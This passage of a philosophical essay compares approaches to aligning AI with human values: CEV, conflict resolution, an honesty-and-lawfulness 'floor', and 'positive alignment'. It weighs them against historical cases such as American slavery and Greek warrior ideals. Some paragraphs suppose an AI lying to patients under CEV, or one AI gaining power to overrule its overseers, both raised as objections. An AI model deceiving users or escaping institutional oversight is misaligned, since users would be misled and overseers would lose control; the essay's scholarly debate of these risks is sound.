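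The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguishes between thick and thin morality. A thick morality includes a culture's particular customs. The people who hold it don't experience it as a universal core with local additions, and they can feel just as strongly about the local parts. An abolitionist in 1800, for example, probably felt as strongly about opposing mixed marriages as about liberty. Any morality that could please everyone would be thin, if it existed at all.

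Leibo and colleagues also deny that there is one correct way of reasoning that all people accept. This weakens the comparison with the two physicists, who already agree about what counts as evidence. The al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's story have studied Bayesian decision theory, which makes his argument easier. Programmers who settled moral questions by revelation might not think that longer reflection would improve anyone's answer.

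Part of the criticism is unfair, though. Leibo and colleagues say the fundamentalists and the atheist discover that they agree on a single extrapolated volition, but in the story they agree only on a procedure, which the fundamentalists still expect to favour Islam. Agreeing on a procedure is quite close to the methods of resolving conflict that Leibo and colleagues recommend. Yudkowsky also thinks a grand unifying moral theory is unlikely, and guesses that people would want a CEV to give civilisation "emergency first aid" without deciding their futures for them.

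A defender of CEV could add an argument that neither paper makes. America in 1800 had courts and a legislature that managed disputes between slave states and free ones, but enslaved people had no say in either. A society can therefore be good at resolving conflicts among those it recognises while treating everyone else terribly. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and they want societies to flourish as well as keep the peace. But many slaveholders thought their society was flourishing. To say they were wrong, we need a standard beyond what they accepted at the time, and extrapolation is one candidate.

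### Constraints that no wish can override

Kazeev and Phan (2026) offer a different standard in *Position*, which urges developers to align AI to "our aspirations, not our flaws". They oppose training AI on people's combined preferences because very many people hold values that the developers publicly reject. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child can't be raised properly without physical punishment.

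Instead, they propose a floor that every AI must respect. The AI's goal is competence, which means solving the user's problem, but it must be accurate, honest and lawful. It may not break any of these constraints to get a better result, and it refuses if it can't help without breaking one. Cultures can still differ above the floor, for example over how much grown children owe their parents.

Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since its only standard is what people would want. For example, patients may stick to a treatment better if someone exaggerates how well it works. If idealised humankind approved of such lies, an AI following CEV would lie, but an AI with the floor would not. Kazeev and Phan argue that the floor has an objective basis because developers can check each part against something other than approval. Developers can compare the AI's claims with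 reality, its advice with the outcome, and its assertions with what it internally represents as true. For lawfulness, they can check whether the AI supports rules that apply predictably to everyone.

The floor would have done some good in 1800, since accurate information would have undermined many defences of slavery. Lawfulness would have been more of a problem, because the law required people to return those who escaped. Kazeev and Phan say they mean predictable and impartial rules, not obedience to every statute, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. But a court can apply a slave code predictably. Honesty would also have been a problem on Huck's raft, where an AI with the floor couldn't have told the slave-hunters that Jim was white. If it had refused to answer, they might have guessed the truth.

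A defender of CEV could criticize this proposal using the argument about fixed lists that Yudkowsky made 22 years earlier. If one of the constraints is wrong, later generations may regret it, and by design even their extrapolated wishes can't override it. Kazeev and Phan could answer that they want developers to publish each version of the floor and let people challenge it. The defender would then ask how to decide a challenge. If the answer depends on what people would accept with better information and more thought, the proposal relies on extrapolation too. Still, a floor has an advantage for the AI systems that companies release now, because auditors can test whether a chatbot lies, but nobody can test what humankind would want after a century of reflection.

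### Flourishing without an endpoint

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, worry that rules against harm set a minimum standard for AI but give it nothing higher to aim for. They want AI to help people flourish, much as a good doctor promotes health as well as preventing disease. Users and communities would decide what flourishing means for them, and many institutions would share oversight. A user might ask an AI to help bring his daily actions into line with his deeper goals, which they call consented guidance. It would be "technocratic imposition" if somebody else chose those goals for him.

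They describe CEV as a forerunner of their approach, but they don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. They are also concerned with many AI systems people use now, rather than one superintelligence that shapes the whole future.

This approach would let each generation revise its own idea of a good life instead of living under a list written today. It gives less protection to people whose own community harms them. A Greek city might choose an AI that prepared its sons for glorious deaths, and a boy who had grown up there might gladly consent. Laukkonen and colleagues reject the view that any preference is acceptable and want people to keep the ability to decide for themselves, but the city could reply that the boy had done so.

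A defender of CEV could use what Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 to argue that CEV doesn't assume a coherent endpoint either. It looks for agreement and may not find any. If reflection could lead humankind to several different stable sets of values, Yudkowsky would accept any that made the world a nice place to live. The defender could also argue that institutions that share oversight will sometimes disagree, and that if one AI became powerful enough to overrule them all, somebody would still have to decide what it should do. Laukkonen and colleagues could fairly respond that it would be better to prevent any AI from gaining that much power.

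### The Americans and the Greeks under the four tests

The disappointment test favours the descendants in both cases if they are happier without slavery or glorious deaths. The ancestors' disappointment counts for little, since they feel it only if somebody shows them the future. The regret test also favours the descendants, because few people in 2000 regret abolition and the ancestors are dead. But if the Greeks' AI taught every generation to love battle, nobody would regret that either. If the abolitionist would have come to accept mixed marriages, conditional regret counts against giving him a veto.

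By the aim test, the abolitionist should welcome the America of 2000 if his only aim was to end slavery, but not if he also wanted to keep the races apart. A peaceful future defeats the Greek's aim completely. Under the informed-choice test, the abolitionist may change his mind, because his disgust probably depends on false beliefs, but the Greek may not, since he has seen men die in battle and knows what he is asking for.
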